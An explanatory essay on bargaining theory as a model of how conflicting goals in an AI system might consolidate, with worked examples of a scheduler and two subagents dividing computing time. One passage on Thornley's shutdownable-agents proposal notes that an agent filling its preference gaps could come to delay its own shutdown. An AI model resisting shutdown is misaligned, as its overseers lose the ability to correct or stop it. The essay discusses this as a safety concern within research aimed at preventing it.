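# Internal bargaining among subagents as a model of how AI preferences consolidate

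## Preferences, subagents and what it means for them to bargain

Internal bargaining is a model of how an agent with conflicting goals decides what to do. It divides the agent into subagents, each with its own goal, and treats the agent's behavior as the agreement they reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* mentions Plato and Bishop Butler among those who compared conflict within a person to conflict among the citizens of a state. Over the past decade, researchers in AI safety have applied the model to artificial systems. Training can leave a system with several unreconciled goals, and people who rely on the system want to know what it will pursue if those goals are reconciled.

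A program that schedules overnight work in a data centre might learn two goals from training, to finish as many jobs as possible and to use as little electricity as possible. Its default plan finishes 600 jobs and uses 500 kilowatt-hours. A fast plan finishes 900 jobs with the same electricity, and a thrifty plan finishes 600 jobs with 300 kilowatt-hours. Each is better than the default for one goal and no worse for the other, so the program will switch from the default to either. Its goals conflict over the fast and thrifty plans, and it keeps whichever of the two it is already running.

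One can describe this program as two subagents, one for output and one for electricity, each able to block a change. A subagent here is any part of a system that an observer describes as having its own goal, even if it isn't a separate physical component.

### Rankings, cycles and gaps

Decision theorists build rankings from one relation, "at least as good as". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for this relation to order a set of options. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An agent prefers one option to another when the relation holds in only one direction, and is indifferent when it holds in both. If the set is finite and both conditions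 hold, one can give each option a number so that better options always have higher numbers.

The standard objection to circular preferences, which violate transitivity, is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay for a preferred swap, whatever she has already paid. If she stopped after the first swap, she would escape the pump, having spent ten cents to get C, which she prefers to A.

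Subagents that each have consistent preferences can still produce a cycle when their preferences are combined. Suppose three subagents rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and decide between each pair by majority vote. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Changing the voting rule does not solve this in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1986 proof by Steedman and Krause that no rule for combining an agent's partial preferences (about cost or safety, for example) into an overall ranking can meet four plausible-looking conditions and always give a complete and transitive result.

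The scheduler's preferences contain no cycle, but they do have a gap, which is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose the thrifty plan is running and an engineer trims the fast plan so that it finishes the same 900 jobs on 490 kilowatt-hours. The program prefers the trimmed version to the original because it finishes as many jobs with less electricity. If the program had been indifferent between the thrifty and fast plans, this small improvement would have made it switch. It stays with the thrifty plan because the electricity subagent would still be worse off after the change. The program therefore has incomplete preferences, meaning that it neither ranks one plan above the other nor treats them as equally good.

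Philosophers call this reasoning the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one either. Some philosophers resist the conclusion, suggesting that the chooser may not know enough about the two careers, or that "better" may be too vague for there to be a settled fact about how they compare. These objections concern the real value of the options, so they have less force when the argument is applied to a program, if its preferences are just its dispositions to choose.

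Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) defines preferences in terms of choices. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. If a single choice were enough to reveal a preference, every agent's preferences would be complete, since an agent facing two options has to do something. An agent that lacks a preference is indifferent if every improvement or worsening of one option would create a preference. For example, someone indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills would prefer whichever envelope gained another bill. The agent has a "preferential gap" if some improvement or worsening would not create a preference, as when a slightly higher salary fails to settle the choice between life as an accountant and life as a clown.

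John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) uses a different outward sign, the agent's tendency to stick with what it has, like a committee that keeps whichever pizza topping it already has. Inertia is quite different from random choice, but the small improvement test applies to both.

Preference gaps matter in practice because some people want to build them into AI agents. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time. An agent that later filled in these gaps could acquire a reason to delay its own shutdown.

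How a gap in an agent's preferences might close depends on its source. Sometimes the agent has a full ranking that it hasn't yet worked out, and the gap can close in only one way. Sometimes the gap can close in several ways, and the existing preferences don't favour any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for gaps that cannot close at all, and gives the example of choosing between destroying the pyramids of Giza and losing the giant panda. A completion is a full ranking that keeps every existing preference and fills the gaps. The scheduler ranks the trimmed fast plan above the original and leaves the thrifty plan unranked against both. This allows five completions, because the thrifty plan could go above both fast plans, below both, between them, or level with either one.

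### Lotteries and the arbitrary scale of utility

A ranking puts options in order but doesn't show how much better one is than another. Subagents that trade concessions need this information, since each has to judge whether a large gain on one issue is worth a small loss on another. Decision theorists measure strength of preference with lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities.

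An expected-utility maximiser gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how to find these numbers with a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. The traveller is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until it is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If this happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok must score 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

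John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences fit that description. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that when B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

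People break independence fairly often. In a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $2,400 to drawing one of 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If the 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, even though the only change was to a part the options shared. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a mistake, so a group of subagents whose joint choices break independence isn't obviously making one.

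The traveller's 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. These numbers are four times the old ones plus one, and they represent the same preferences, as would any other positive multiple of the old numbers plus any constant. This causes no problem for a single agent, but *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* points out that the sum of different agents' utilities is poorly defined, because each agent's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number.

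The scheduler example shows how bad this can get. Suppose the scheduler can also choose a balanced plan that finishes 780 jobs on 360 kilowatt-hours, and that each subagent's utility rises linearly with jobs finished or electricity saved, from 0 at its worst plan to 1 at its best.

| Plan | Output utility | Electricity utility | Sum | Sum with output × 10 | Sum with electricity × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
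| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Thrifty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

On the original scores, the balanced plan has the highest sum. Multiplying the output subagent's scores by ten doesn't change its preferences, but it makes the fast plan win. Doing the same for the electricity subagent makes the thrifty plan win. The choice of zero doesn't affect the result, because adding a constant to one subagent's scores raises every plan's sum equally, but it does matter for rules that multiply utilities together. The subagents' preferences don't determine which column is right, because two people could make all the same choices, including between lotteries, even if one finds the options anywhere from wonderful to unbearable and the other finds them all rather poor.

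### The terms of a bargain

Bargaining lets subagents reach a decision without first finding a common scale. Besides the available outcomes, they need a disagreement point, which is what each subagent gets if they reach no agreement. If the scheduler falls back on its default plan whenever its subagents deadlock, the disagreement point is 0 for both, and both can do better by agreeing. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes that can't be improved for one subagent without making another worse off. The fast, balanced and thrifty plans all lie on it. A coin toss between fast and thrifty lies below the frontier because it gives each subagent an expected utility of one half, and the balanced plan gives both of them more.

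The frontier rules out some outcomes but still leaves more than one to choose from. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one outcome, given the set of available outcomes and the disagreement point. The best known is John Nash's, published in 1950.

Subagents can also bargain over weights, the numbers that multiply their utilities before the system adds them into one function, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. Andrew Critch describes this arrangement in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) for two parties who build a machine to serve them both, but he rejects it for parties whose beliefs differ. On the original scores in the table, the balanced plan wins when the output subagent's weight is between 0.5 and 1.75 times the electricity subagent's. Above that range the fast plan wins, and below it the thrifty plan does. Multiplying a subagent's weight by ten has the same effect as multiplying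 its utilities by ten, so the weights are meaningful only after someone has chosen the scales for the utilities.

A contract is a binding agreement among subagents about how they will act or vote later. The output subagent might agree not to block the thrifty plan in weeks when electricity is expensive, in return for choosing the plan in other weeks. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that contracts can fill in preferences that the system as a whole lacked. Contracts are one route to consolidation, the process by which a system with conflicting preferences comes to act on a single ranking of outcomes.

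### Two readings of "subagent"

Talk of subagents that sign contracts raises the question of what, physically, does the signing.

On a descriptive reading, subagents summarise a system's choices, and no actual bargaining has to take place. Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* that a committee whose members each hold a veto can reproduce any preferences without cycles, and that a finite committee is enough when the set of options is finite. The argument doesn't depend on how the system works inside. The scheduler could be a single network with no internal division, and the gap in its preferences could come from missing information or a limit on computing time. Two veto-holders would still describe its choices just as well.

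On the mechanistic reading, the system contains distinct components that pursue different goals, and their interaction produces its behaviour. A market fits this reading because its traders exist separately and are easy to identify. Such components are harder to identify in a brain or a neural network. Wentworth imagined an AI that could work out a person's goals from a complete map of their brain's connections. He thought it more likely to find several optimisers negotiating with one another than a single one, but he doubted that either picture was complete.

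Research on human preferences gives some reason for caution about such bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many authors think a person's overall preferences follow from partial ones, such as preferences about cost or beauty. Others think people construct an overall preference when asked for it, and that the partial preferences are often rationalisations added afterwards. If the second view is right, an observer who infers subagents from a person's choices may be describing something that did not cause those choices.

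Even if the scheduler's choices can be described as those of a committee, and the members of a real committee would gain by signing a contract, a bargaining argument does not show that the scheduler will come to act as if it had signed one. For that to happen, something in the system must be able to make and keep a commitment, or an outside process must produce the same result. Training might be such a process if acting that way earned more reward, but that claim needs its own evidence.

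### One goal, and the same goal?

Even if bargaining leaves a system with one goal, that goal may depend on what happened beforehand, as the scheduler shows.

Suppose the program's subagents bargain over permanent weights, that any agreement must be unanimous, and that the plan running when they begin stays in force if they fail to agree. If they begin from the default, both stand to gain from a deal, and they can agree on the balanced plan. But if an operator happened to offer the fast plan the evening before and the program accepted it, the disagreement point is 1 for output and 0 for electricity. The output subagent already has its best outcome, so it will accept only weights that keep the fast plan ranked first. If the operator had offered the thrifty plan instead, the electricity subagent would have had no reason to concede anything.

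In each case the scheduler ends with a complete ranking and a single utility function. The subagents and available plans are the same, but the function differs because of one evening's offer. This is an example of history dependence, in which the same subagents, with the same final options, end with different goals because earlier events or agreements differed.

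## 1950 to 1975: How bargaining theory picks one compromise

The scheduler's final goal depended on which plan was running when its subagents began to bargain. Economists developed much of the theory that explains this between 1950 and 1975, with buyers and sellers or employers and unions in mind. Their results require only parties with utility functions and a set of possible outcomes, so they also apply to subagents.

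### A weighted sum with the weights left blank

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 limits what a single combined goal can look like. His paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, dealt with the welfare of a society, but the theorem holds for any group. It assumes that the group and each of its members maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. It also assumes the Pareto condition, under which the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights.

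In outline, the proof starts with the Pareto condition, which makes the group indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' utilities. In a coin toss between two outcomes, each member's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for those outcomes, and the group's must be halfway between its own. At any other odds, the expected utilities are averages weighted by those odds. Only a function without curvature fits this pattern, so the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

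The theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents who cannot communicate might still compromise. It gives a version of the theorem that allows weights of zero, so a system that ignored one of its subagents entirely would satisfy that version.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights on separate grounds, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. He argued that an impartial person would judge a situation as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in it, so her expected utility would be the average of everyone's utilities. This works only if the utilities are already on a common scale, which subagents lack.

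*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds axioms that determine the weights. The resulting rule gives each member's worst option a score of 0 and its best a score of 1, then adds up the scores. The scores still depend on the choice of axioms, since one set scales the utilities over the options currently available and another scales them over every option that could conceivably arise.

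### Nash's product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked a different question: which outcome should two rational bargainers expect to reach?

Suppose subagents A and B have to divide an hour of computing time. B's utility is the fraction of the hour it receives. A's utility is the square root of its fraction, so it benefits most from its first few minutes. To reach a utility of uA, A needs uA² of the hour, which leaves B with at most uB = 1 − uA². This curve is the Pareto frontier. The subagents can also leave time idle, so every outcome below the curve is available. If they fail to agree, neither gets any time, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

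Adding the two utilities, which already run from 0 to 1, gives uA + 1 − uA². The sum is highest at uA = 0.5, where A gets 15 minutes and B's utility is 0.75.

Nash considered two bargainers who are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Instead of adding their utilities, he set four conditions for the outcome. The bargainers never settle for one outcome when another would be better for both. If the set of available utilities is the same after they swap places, they receive equal utility. Changing the zero or the unit of either utility function doesn't change which outcome they choose. If some options are removed but the outcome they would have chosen remains, they still choose it. This last condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is separate from the independence axiom for lotteries.

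The only rule that meets all these conditions picks the outcome that maximises the product of the gains, (uA − dA) × (uB − dB), where dA and dB are the utilities at the disagreement point. In the example the product is uA × (1 − uA²), which is highest when uA = 1/√3, or about 0.577. B's utility is then about 0.667. A gets 20 minutes and B gets 40.

Nash's proof can be followed on this example. Multiplying A's utilities by √3 and B's by 1.5 changes neither subagent's preferences. The outcome with the highest product is now (1, 1), and the frontier is vB = 1.5 − 0.5vA², where vA and vB are the new utilities. The frontier touches the line vA + vB = 2 at (1, 1) and lies below it everywhere else. Now suppose the available outcomes filled a square that contains all the original ones, has one side along that line, and stays the same when A and B are swapped. In this larger problem, the bargainers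 must get equal utility and as much of it as possible, so they choose (1, 1). Removing the added outcomes keeps (1, 1) available, so they still choose it. In the original units, that is (0.577, 0.667).

The product rule needs no common scale because it compares percentages. At Nash's solution, moving a few seconds from B to A would raise A's gain and lower B's by the same small percentage. Changing the units of utility doesn't change either percentage.

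Nash's conditions specify the outcome of a negotiation but not the steps that lead to it. Treutlein reviews later models that describe those steps. In the most common one, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the parties take turns making offers, and each rejection can carry a small risk that talks break down. If that risk is 10% in the example, A would claim a utility of 0.607 for itself if it went first, and B would offer A 0.547 if B went first. With a risk of 1%, these offers are 0.580 and 0.574. As the risk approaches zero, they converge on Nash's 0.577.

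### Power, fallbacks and threats

Without the symmetry condition, the rule can allow for unequal bargaining power by maximising (uA − dA)^α × (uB − dB)^(1−α), where α is A's share of the power. If A has two-thirds of the power, it gets half the hour, and the utilities are (0.707, 0.5). In the alternating-offers model, power can come from patience, since a party that discounts the future heavily is in a weaker position. But as α runs from 0 to 1, the solution passes through every point on the frontier, so this version of the rule can fit any efficient division after the fact unless an observer can measure power independently. For instance, A gets 15 minutes when the sum of the utilities is maximised, and it would get the same under Nash's rule with 40% of the power.

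The solution also depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that if talks fail, B still gets half the hour and the other half stands idle. The disagreement point is now (0, 0.5), and the product to maximise is uA × (0.5 − uA²). The solution moves to (0.408, 0.833), and A gets 10 minutes. If B were guaranteed 54 minutes, A would get 2. Under Nash's rule, A always gets a third of the time that would otherwise stand idle.

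*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can make threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and the product rule then picks the outcome. A threat can be worth making even when carrying it out would hurt the party that makes it, if it would hurt the other party enough.

In Treutlein's example game, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 3 if neither does. If only player 1 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 5. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, Nash's rule picks (4, 4). But player 2 also has a hostile action that can leave player 1 with −3 and player 2 with 2. Once player 2 commits to taking that action if they fail to agree, the rule picks (2.5, 4.75), which the players can reach with a lottery between (2, 5) and (4, 4). Player 1 ends up worse off than if nobody had bargained, even though player 2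 never carries out the threat.

All this assumes that player 2 would go through with an action that hurts itself. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, consider enforcement much less of a problem in a repeated game with contracts than in Nash's one-off version. Treutlein also questions whether rational agents should give in to coercion. If they shouldn't, a threat shouldn't count as the disagreement point. So even an observer who knew every threat that A and B could make wouldn't know which threats affected the bargain.

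### The disputed condition

Critics have long objected to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a new limit stops A from using more than 30 minutes of the hour. Nash's solution gives A only 20 minutes, so the limit doesn't change the outcome. Yet A has lost its best outcomes while B could still get the whole hour, so one might expect A's position to weaken. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes the objection as being that the condition requires the same choice even when a smaller set of options has shifted the balance of power.

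Nash's defence was that if two rational people would agree on an outcome, they should also be willing to agree not to pursue other outcomes they weren't going to choose anyway. Ruling those out in advance should make no difference to what they choose.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, used a different set of axioms and obtained a different unique solution. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for:

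(uA − dA) / (mA − dA) = (uB − dB) / (mB − dB)

Here mA and mB are the highest utilities that A and B could get. In the original example both are 1, so each subagent gets a utility of 0.618, and A gets about 23 minutes. With the 30-minute limit, mA falls to 0.707. A's utility then drops to 0.518 and B's rises to 0.732, with A getting 16 minutes.

The scaled sum moves in the opposite direction. A's utilities now run only from 0 to 0.707, so scoring its best available option as 1 stretches them. As a result, limiting how much time A can use doubles the time it gets, from 15 to 30 minutes.

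Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule satisfies a condition called monotonicity, which says that a party should not end up with less than before when new options appear and the other party's best possible utility stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this condition. Suppose an engineer finds a new way to run the program that gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0.6, and the subagents can also use lotteries between this plan and the old divisions. For any utility A gets, B can now do at least as well as before, and the best possible utility for each is still 1. But Nash's rule picks the new plan, and B's utility falls from 0.667 to 0.6. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would raise both subagents to 0.724.

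No rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity while meeting the other standard conditions. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that Nash's solution is the only standard one that satisfies independence, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's is the only standard one that satisfies monotonicity.

Independence has one advantage for predicting a system that ends up with a single goal. An agent with a fixed utility function doesn't change its choice when an option it wasn't going to take disappears, and Nash's rule behaves the same way. The resemblance is only partial because, as Peitler and Schlag point out, neither rule amounts to maximising a single expected-utility ranking. This conflict came up again in work on coalitions in the 2020s.

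### From an outcome to a weight

If Harsanyi's assumptions hold, a consolidated system maximises some weighted sum of its subagents' utilities, and the slope of the frontier determines which weights fit a given compromise. With weight w on A and 1 − w on B, the system maximises w × uA + (1 − w) × uB. On the example's frontier, a small increase in A's utility lowers B's utility by 2uA times that amount. At the system's best point, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss, so w = (1 − w) × 2uA, which gives w = 2uA / (1 + 2uA). At Nash's solution, 2uA is 1.155 and w is 0.536.

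| Rule | Disagreement point | A's utility | B's utility | A's minutes | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0, 0) | 0.577 | 0.667 | 20 | 0.536 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0, 0) | 0.618 | 0.618 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Scaled sum | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Nash, A with two-thirds of the power | (0, 0) | 0.707 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.586 |
| Nash | (0, 0.5) | 0.408 | 0.833 | 10 | 0.449 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0, 0.5) | 0.437 | 0.809 | 11 | 0.466 |
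| Scaled sum | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.5 |

The second Kalai–Smorodinsky result takes each subagent's best possible utility only from outcomes that leave the other at least as well off as at the disagreement point. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* justifies this restriction on the grounds that outcomes nobody could reach by voluntary agreement shouldn't affect the bargain. Treutlein's definition counts every feasible outcome and would give (0.5, 0.75) instead.

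With equal power and nothing to fall back on, the three rules give weights on A between 0.5 and 0.553. Changing B's fallback has a larger effect. Under Nash's rule, the weight on A drops from 0.536 to 0.449 when B's fallback is half the hour, and to 0.267 when it is 54 minutes. Knowing the fallback would therefore help more in predicting this system's eventual goal than knowing which of the three rules it follows.

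The scaled sum ignores the disagreement point, so a party may do better to refuse the result. If B could get 48 minutes without a deal, the scaled sum would still assign it 45. Treutlein objects to another rescaling method, based on the variance of each party's utilities, because it too can leave a party worse off than with no deal.

As with the scheduler, the weights depend on the utility scales. If A's utilities were ten times as large, Nash's rule would still give A 20 minutes, but the weight on A would be 0.104.

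The different parts of a system also need to use the same weights. Suppose one component can trade one unit of A's utility for one of B's, while another can trade one of A's for two of B's. If the first moves 1.5 units from B to A, and the second takes one unit from A to give B two, both subagents gain half a unit. Treutlein proves more generally that several parties acting separately cannot reach the overall frontier if they maximise different weighted sums, provided that their contributions add up and their individual frontiers are smooth.

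### Straight lines and corners

The slope identifies both the point and the weight only because the example's frontier is a smooth curve. If A's utility were also just its fraction of the hour, the frontier would be the straight line uB = 1 − uA. Nash's rule would pick (0.5, 0.5), and the matching weight on A would be 0.5. But with equal weights, every way of dividing the full hour has the same weighted sum. A system that kept only the weights, and not the agreement, would be indifferent between sharing the hour equally and giving all of it to A. With any other weight, it would give the whole hour to one subagent.

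The weight also contains no information about the bargain. If B held half the hour outright, the solution would be (0.25, 0.75). If A had two-thirds of the power and neither had a fallback, it would be (0.667, 0.333). The slope is the same at both points, so the weight is 0.5 in each case. To carry out the agreement, the system would have to store the division as well as the weights.

Straight frontiers can arise in ordinary bargains. Nash noted that when bargainers can pay each other, and money is a good enough measure of utility for both, the frontier is a straight line and his rule splits the profit equally.

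Treutlein shows how this could go wrong when two players act separately. Their agreed total is (1, 1), but each can contribute to it in many ways. If player 1 contributes 2 to itself and −1 to player 2, while player 2 contributes 0.5 to each, the total is (2.5, −0.5). Player 2 is worse off than with no agreement, even though each contribution could have been part of the agreed outcome. Treutlein thinks this is unlikely in practice, because the players' individual frontiers would need straight stretches with exactly the same slope.

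At a corner, the same outcome maximises the weighted sum for many weights. Nash illustrated his rule with Bill and Jack, who barter nine items. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, so that Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This deal maximises the weighted sum whenever Jack's weight is between two and three times Bill's. If Jack's weight is less than twice Bill's, the sum is larger when Bill keeps the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack. If it is more than three times Bill's, the sum is larger when Jack keeps the knife, which is worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack.

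When a system chooses from a finite list of plans and lotteries between them, as the scheduler does, its frontier consists of straight segments and corners. The scheduler's balanced plan is at a corner, which is why it remained the best choice across a wide range of weights.

### What the subagents' goals leave open

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule each give exactly one answer once the available utilities and the disagreement point are known. But an observer who knew everything A and B want still couldn't tell which rule they would follow, or what would happen to the hour if they failed to agree, since that depends on who controls the computer beforehand. Both rules also assume that the parties settle everything at once, which real bargainers often don't.

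*On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) shows how the bargaining rule could depend on the way agreements are enforced. In the opening example, two people make a product worth $1, but either could steal the unfinished version and sell it for 60 cents. A social norm against stealing works only if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. If they split the dollar equally, a penalty of 10 cents is sufficient. If they split it 70–30, the penalty has to be 30 cents, because the person with the smaller share would gain that much by stealing. The equal split is therefore the norm that needs the smallest penalty.

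Tatur then changes how enforcement works. If anyone who tries to take more than their share has a fixed chance of being caught, and gets nothing if caught, the easiest norm to sustain is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Another form of enforcement leads to Nash's. In the case of A and B, A would get 30 minutes under the equal split, 23 under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 20 under Nash. Tatur's theory shows that people with the same goals could have reason to settle on different rules, depending on enforcement. Because it concerns norms among people, it doesn't show that subagents would follow any of these rules.

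The result can depend on how an observer counts the subagents. Suppose the observer describes A as two subagents with the same goal, both of which benefit from any time that A receives. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule still gives that goal 23 minutes. Nash's rule multiplies by A's gain twice, which raises the goal's time from 20 minutes to 30. The scaled sum gives it the whole hour. Treutlein sees this sensitivity as a reason to prefer Nash's rule to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, because two agents who share a goal should count for more than one. But if "subagent" only summarises a system's choices, those choices may not determine whether A is one subagent or two.

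## 1977 to 2004: When the order of agreements changes the result

Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both treat a negotiation as a single event, but many negotiations happen in stages, because some options appear late or because the parties take one issue at a time. An early agreement then becomes the disagreement point for the next round, since each party can refuse any new deal that leaves it worse off than the old one.

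### Two routes to the same hour

Suppose subagents A and B can't yet divide the hour of computing time, and can only choose between two plans or hold a lottery between them. One plan gives A a utility of 0.2 and B nothing, and the other gives B 0.8 and A nothing. On a graph, the lotteries form a straight line from (0.2, 0) to (0, 0.8). If both subagents get zero utility without an agreement, Nash's rule picks the midpoint of the line, which is a fair coin toss with expected utilities of 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B.

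Then the whole hour becomes available, with the same frontier as before, uB = 1 − uA². If the subagents can't agree on how to divide it, the coin toss goes ahead. Nash's rule now maximises (uA − 0.1) × (0.6 − uA²). This product is highest when 3uA² − 0.2uA − 0.6 = 0, which gives A a utility of 0.482 and B 0.768. A gets 14 minutes, instead of the 20 it would have got from a single bargain over the hour.

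If the early plans had instead offered A 0.8 or B 0.2, the first agreement would have been (0.4, 0.1), and A would have finished with 29 minutes.

| Rule | Early plans | First agreement | Final agreement | A's minutes | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | None | None | (0.577, 0.667) | 20 | 0.536 |
| Nash | A 0.2 or B 0.8 | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.482, 0.768) | 14 | 0.491 |
| Nash | A 0.8 or B 0.2 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.697, 0.514) | 29 | 0.582 |
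| Kalai–Smorodinsky | None | None | (0.618, 0.618) | 23 | 0.553 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A 0.2 or B 0.8 | (0.1, 0.4) | (0.500, 0.750) | 15 | 0.500 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A 0.8 or B 0.2 | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.702, 0.507) | 30 | 0.584 |

The subagents and the final options are the same in every row. Within each rule, the rows differ in the rate at which the early plans let the subagents trade utility. In the first set of plans, B loses four units of utility for each unit A gains, so B gains four times as much as A under Nash's rule. The second bargain only partly offsets this difference.

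The early plans affect the result more than the choice of rule did in a single bargain, where the weight on A ranged only from 0.5 to 0.553. Rachmilevitch (2023) explains that Nash's solution to any single bargain lies between the outcome with the highest sum of utilities and the one with equal gains. For A, those outcomes are 0.5 and 0.618. Under Nash's rule, one staged result falls below that range and the other above it.

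### Kalai's step-by-step test

Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977 that a good rule should give the same result with or without the early stage. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, gives a formal version. Let S be a set of options inside a larger set T, and let F(S, d) be the outcome that the rule picks from S when the disagreement point is d. The rule passes the test if, for every such pair of sets,

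F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)).

The parties can then solve the smaller problem first and use its solution as their fallback in the larger one without changing the final outcome. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both lack this property, as the table shows.

Kalai used this test, together with other conditions, to single out the proportional rules. A proportional rule starts at the disagreement point and raises everyone's utility in a fixed ratio until the available options run out. If the ratio is one to one, both parties gain equally, so either set of early plans leads to a first agreement of (0.16, 0.16). The hour then leads to (0.618, 0.618), with a weight on A of 0.553. A single bargain gives the same result. Each stage moves the subagents further along the same straight line, so where they stop on the way doesn't affect the result.

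Equal gains also satisfies both independence and monotonicity, which no rule could combine with the other standard conditions. It does so by dropping the condition that a change of units shouldn't affect the outcome. If A's utilities were ten times as large, equal gains would leave A with about 35 seconds of the hour. Using a different fixed ratio of gains would change the outcome just as much. An observer therefore has to know the scale of the utilities, though no longer the history.

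*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two views among bargaining theorists of what utility numbers mean. Under Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the numbers have no meaning beyond each party's own preferences. Under rules that equalize gains or maximize the sum of utilities, they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Firms that bargain over money have such a measure, but subagents may not.

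Equal gains can also be wasteful. Suppose the only early plan could give A 0.8 but B no more than 0.2. The rule stops at (0.2, 0.2), even though A could have more without B getting less. Letting A take the rest would avoid this waste, but the rule would then fail Kalai's test, because A would enter the second bargain with 0.8 and finish with 0.860 instead of 0.618.

Maximising the sum of utilities avoids the problem only if the subagents can't insist on keeping what they already have. In that case, the outcome is (0.5, 0.75) whatever happened earlier. If they can insist, the first set of early plans gives B 0.8, which it keeps, and the final outcome is (0.447, 0.8). The second set leads to (0.8, 0.36). A gets 12 minutes by the first route and 38 by the second, a wider gap than under Nash's rule. Rachmilevitch's *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) shows that this rule, which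 maximises the sum while leaving nobody below their fallback, does pass a weaker version of the test, and is the only rule that meets both that version and several standard conditions. Relaxing one of those conditions allows only one other rule, equal gains.

### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty resolves

Early agreements can also concern options that may never appear. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of the two sets of early plans is available to A and B. If they wait for the toss, Nash's rule gives them (0.1, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.1), for an average of (0.25, 0.25). If they agree beforehand, they can promise B its 0.8 under one set and A its 0.8 under the other, which gives each an expected utility of 0.4. Maximising the sum gives an average of (0.4, 0.4) whether they agree before or after the toss, because it picks the same two plans in both cases.

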